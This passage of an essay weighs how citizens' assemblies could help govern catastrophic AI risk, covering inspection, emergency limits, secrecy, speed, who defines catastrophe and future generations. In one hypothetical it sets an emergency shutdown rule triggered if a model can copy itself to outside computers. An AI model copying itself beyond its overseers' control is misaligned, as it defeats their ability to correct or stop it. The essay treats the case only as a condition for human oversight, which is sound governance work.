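Ordinary people cannot tell by visiting a data centre whether a company has slowed down, so an assembly would depend on inspectors. The assembly could question them in public, compare the accounts of American and Chinese inspectors, and say whether it found the evidence convincing. This would have some value, since a member from Kenya or Brazil has no obvious reason to help either country cheat. But governments would probably trust their own intelligence agencies over an assembly of 100 strangers.

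The membership could cause difficulties too. If an assembly of 100 mirrored the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and 4 from the United States. Americans might object to those numbers, and Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their own government.

The assembly would be more useful for setting the limits that inspectors check. An inspector can report whether a model exceeds a limit, but the limit itself reflects how much danger someone has decided to accept. Companies currently set these limits themselves. On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord promising to have outsiders assess their safety practices. The promises are voluntary, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says they do not seem to go much further than what leading companies had already promised.

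### Other proposals

In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Connected by Data, the British organisation behind the People's Panel, set out five ways to consult people worldwide:

- panels that review the results of international AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- a series of local discussions in many countries
- a large online consultation that uses technology to combine people's views
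- adding questions about AI to assemblies on other subjects.

Only the first of these would regularly present citizens with scientific evidence about catastrophic risk, assuming the summits and reports continued to cover it.

Connected by Data is also the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen panels part of international decisions about AI. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance later that month. In September it held workshops to design a kit for running community assemblies. The campaign's stated goals concern people's experience of AI, local decisions and sustainable development, and do not mention catastrophe.

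Supporters disagree about whether to start globally or locally. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) see a global assembly as a counterweight to national rivalry and report that people were already setting one up, with climate change as its first subject. DemocracyNext argues for local and regional panels. Local panels are easier to run and more likely to change something, but extinction is the clearest example of a danger that no town can handle alone.

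In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a more modest plan that would use the American government's buying power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

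Frazier gives the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, which would test models trained on each constitution and warn the council of new dangers. This division of work is sensible, and the council's three months of training would answer some worries about expertise. However, experts from government and industry would write the training materials, so companies would help teach the people judging their drafts. The plan also would not settle how quickly companies should build models, because it affects only how the models behave.

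### Which decisions suit citizens

In *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, Xiyue trusts citizens to set values and acceptable risk but not to diagnose technical incidents. Xiyue adds that an assembly could set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and says that most people would refuse the trade if asked. In the poll she cites, 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards, but favouring a pause is different from refusing Altman's trade. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, observes that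 polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. A citizen panel could ask its members directly whether they would accept Altman's trade, and give them time to think about what they would lose either way.

Setting emergency limits in advance is the most original part of Xiyue's scheme. In a hypothetical example, an assembly might decide that officials can order a company to switch off a model for 30 days if two independent laboratories find that it can copy itself to outside computers. Any longer shutdown would need a vote in parliament. In an emergency, specialists would judge whether the model had met the condition, and officials could act within hours. The assembly would not have to estimate the chance of extinction, and it would decide before a frightening event could influence its members.

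Citizens are also suited to reviewing officials' conduct afterwards, because they would compare it with rules that already existed. But the reviewers need to stay in place long enough to do this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on short-lived panels and neglecting the lasting groups through which people normally hold power to account. A panel that disbands after four days cannot check whether anyone followed its advice, whereas members with two-year terms, as in Frazier's plan, could.

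### When the acceptable risk depends on a disputed estimate

Xiyue's division is hardest to follow when experts disagree about the facts, because a panel may then have to take sides to apply its limit.

The best reply is to ask for conditional answers. Organisers could ask whether members would want to pause AI development if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose a panel supports a pause whenever the chance is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both figures are above the panel's threshold, so members would not have to choose between them.

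If the panel set its limit at 1 in 100 instead, the experts' estimate would be above it and the superforecasters' below it, so members would have to decide whom to believe. Conditional answers therefore solve the problem for some limits but only narrow it for others. It would be more useful to know how much a pause would reduce the chance of extinction than how high that chance is, but the reduction is harder to estimate. People who struggle to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 may also give inconsistent answers, though comparisons with familiar risks should help.

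The Cambridge board of 1976 faced a similar mixture of facts and values. Its members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and after months of hearings they allowed the genetic research to go ahead under safeguards. Observer calls this a vindication of public trust, partly because the safeguards resembled those that scientists had recommended and partly because Cambridge became a centre of biotechnology. The biotechnology argument is weak, since companies had good reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT anyway. But the resemblance between the safeguards shows that residents could follow a technical dispute about a possible epidemic without panicking or ignoring it. They could draw on fairly developed scientific recommendations, though, and experts on AI catastrophe are further from agreeing on a set of their own.

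### Secrets and speed

Xiyue also warns that some information is dangerous to share. If evaluators find that a model can help someone make a virus, it would be reckless to tell 100 members of the public exactly how. But to decide whether to allow such a model, members usually need to know only how much it helps, how sure the evaluators are, and whether other evaluators agree. A few members could also receive security clearance and check the details. The rest would have to take someone's word for the evidence, as most legislators do with military secrets. These safeguards are adequate for decisions about acceptable risk, but much weaker if the assembly's main purpose is to be a witness that rival governments believe.

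Assemblies are also slow. The Swiss organisers published their report about three months after the members went home, and recruitment had started well before that. Landemore proposes three stages that run at different speeds. The first would use AI systems to consult a large part of humanity within months. People would then deliberate online, and finally national assemblies would feed into a global one, whose conclusions could replace the earlier results. She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, and that the values expressed by AI models are often more extreme than those of the people being consulted. That stage would also rely on the companies' own systems to ask the questions and summarise the answers.

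That plan was about what AI is for. Writing in August, Landemore left it to world leaders to protect people from extinction. A month later, she and Tang proposed that citizens help set the pace of AI development, which would give them a much more direct role in managing the danger.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* gives another answer, that slowing decisions down may be part of the point because it leaves time to consider safety. This works if development pauses until the decision is made. South Korea stopped building its reactors while the panel sat, and Cambridge asked Harvard to hold off on its riskier experiments. AI companies face no similar obligation, so if an assembly took a year to recommend a slower pace, the systems it had discussed might already be out of date. Development would have to slow down before the assembly could properly consider whether it should. The only good way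 around this is to set conditions in advance, which works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

### Who defines the catastrophe

Citizens could also help decide what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had largely defined the subject. They wrote that much of the field relied on particular beliefs, including that humanity should use technology to transform itself and that the number of people who could live in the distant future matters enormously. They thought it undemocratic to let these beliefs shape decisions that affect the whole species, and wanted wider participation in the study of such risks.

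Their argument applies best to the vaguer half of Bostrom's definition, the drastic loss of humanity's potential. If people lived contentedly on Earth for a million years and never settled other planets, someone who hopes for a galaxy-wide civilisation might call that a catastrophe, but most people probably would not. A panel could discuss such cases and show which futures its members would regard as losses. Survey researchers could then ask about those futures instead of leaving each respondent to imagine a different one.

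Cremer and Kemp's argument is weaker against concern about extinction itself. Almost everyone who has considered the death of all eight billion people thinks it would be terrible, whatever they believe about other planets. A field's narrow membership also doesn't show that its estimates are wrong, though it makes shared errors more likely. And a national panel would itself be a small group deciding for everyone else, since people in Nigeria or Indonesia have as much to lose from an AI catastrophe as people in Switzerland.

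### People who do not yet exist

Even a global assembly with members from Nigeria and Indonesia could not include people who have not been born, so the usual suggestion is to appoint someone to speak for them. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested this in Japan by having small groups divide money between themselves and later groups. When one member was assigned to represent the later groups, 60% of groups chose the option that was better for those later groups, compared with 28% of groups without a representative.

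So a representative can change what people decide, but the later groups in that experiment were certain to exist and plainly wanted more money. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs them or is bad for anyone. A representative would have to take a side in that dispute before speaking for them. Those people would also have an interest in the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, so a representative could argue for speed as well as for caution, and no one could ever confirm that the representative had misjudged their wishes.

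This objection has no good reply. It applies equally to parliaments, companies and groups of experts, so it is no reason to prefer any of them to a panel. Organisers can at least make sure members hear both sides of the argument about how much future generations matter.
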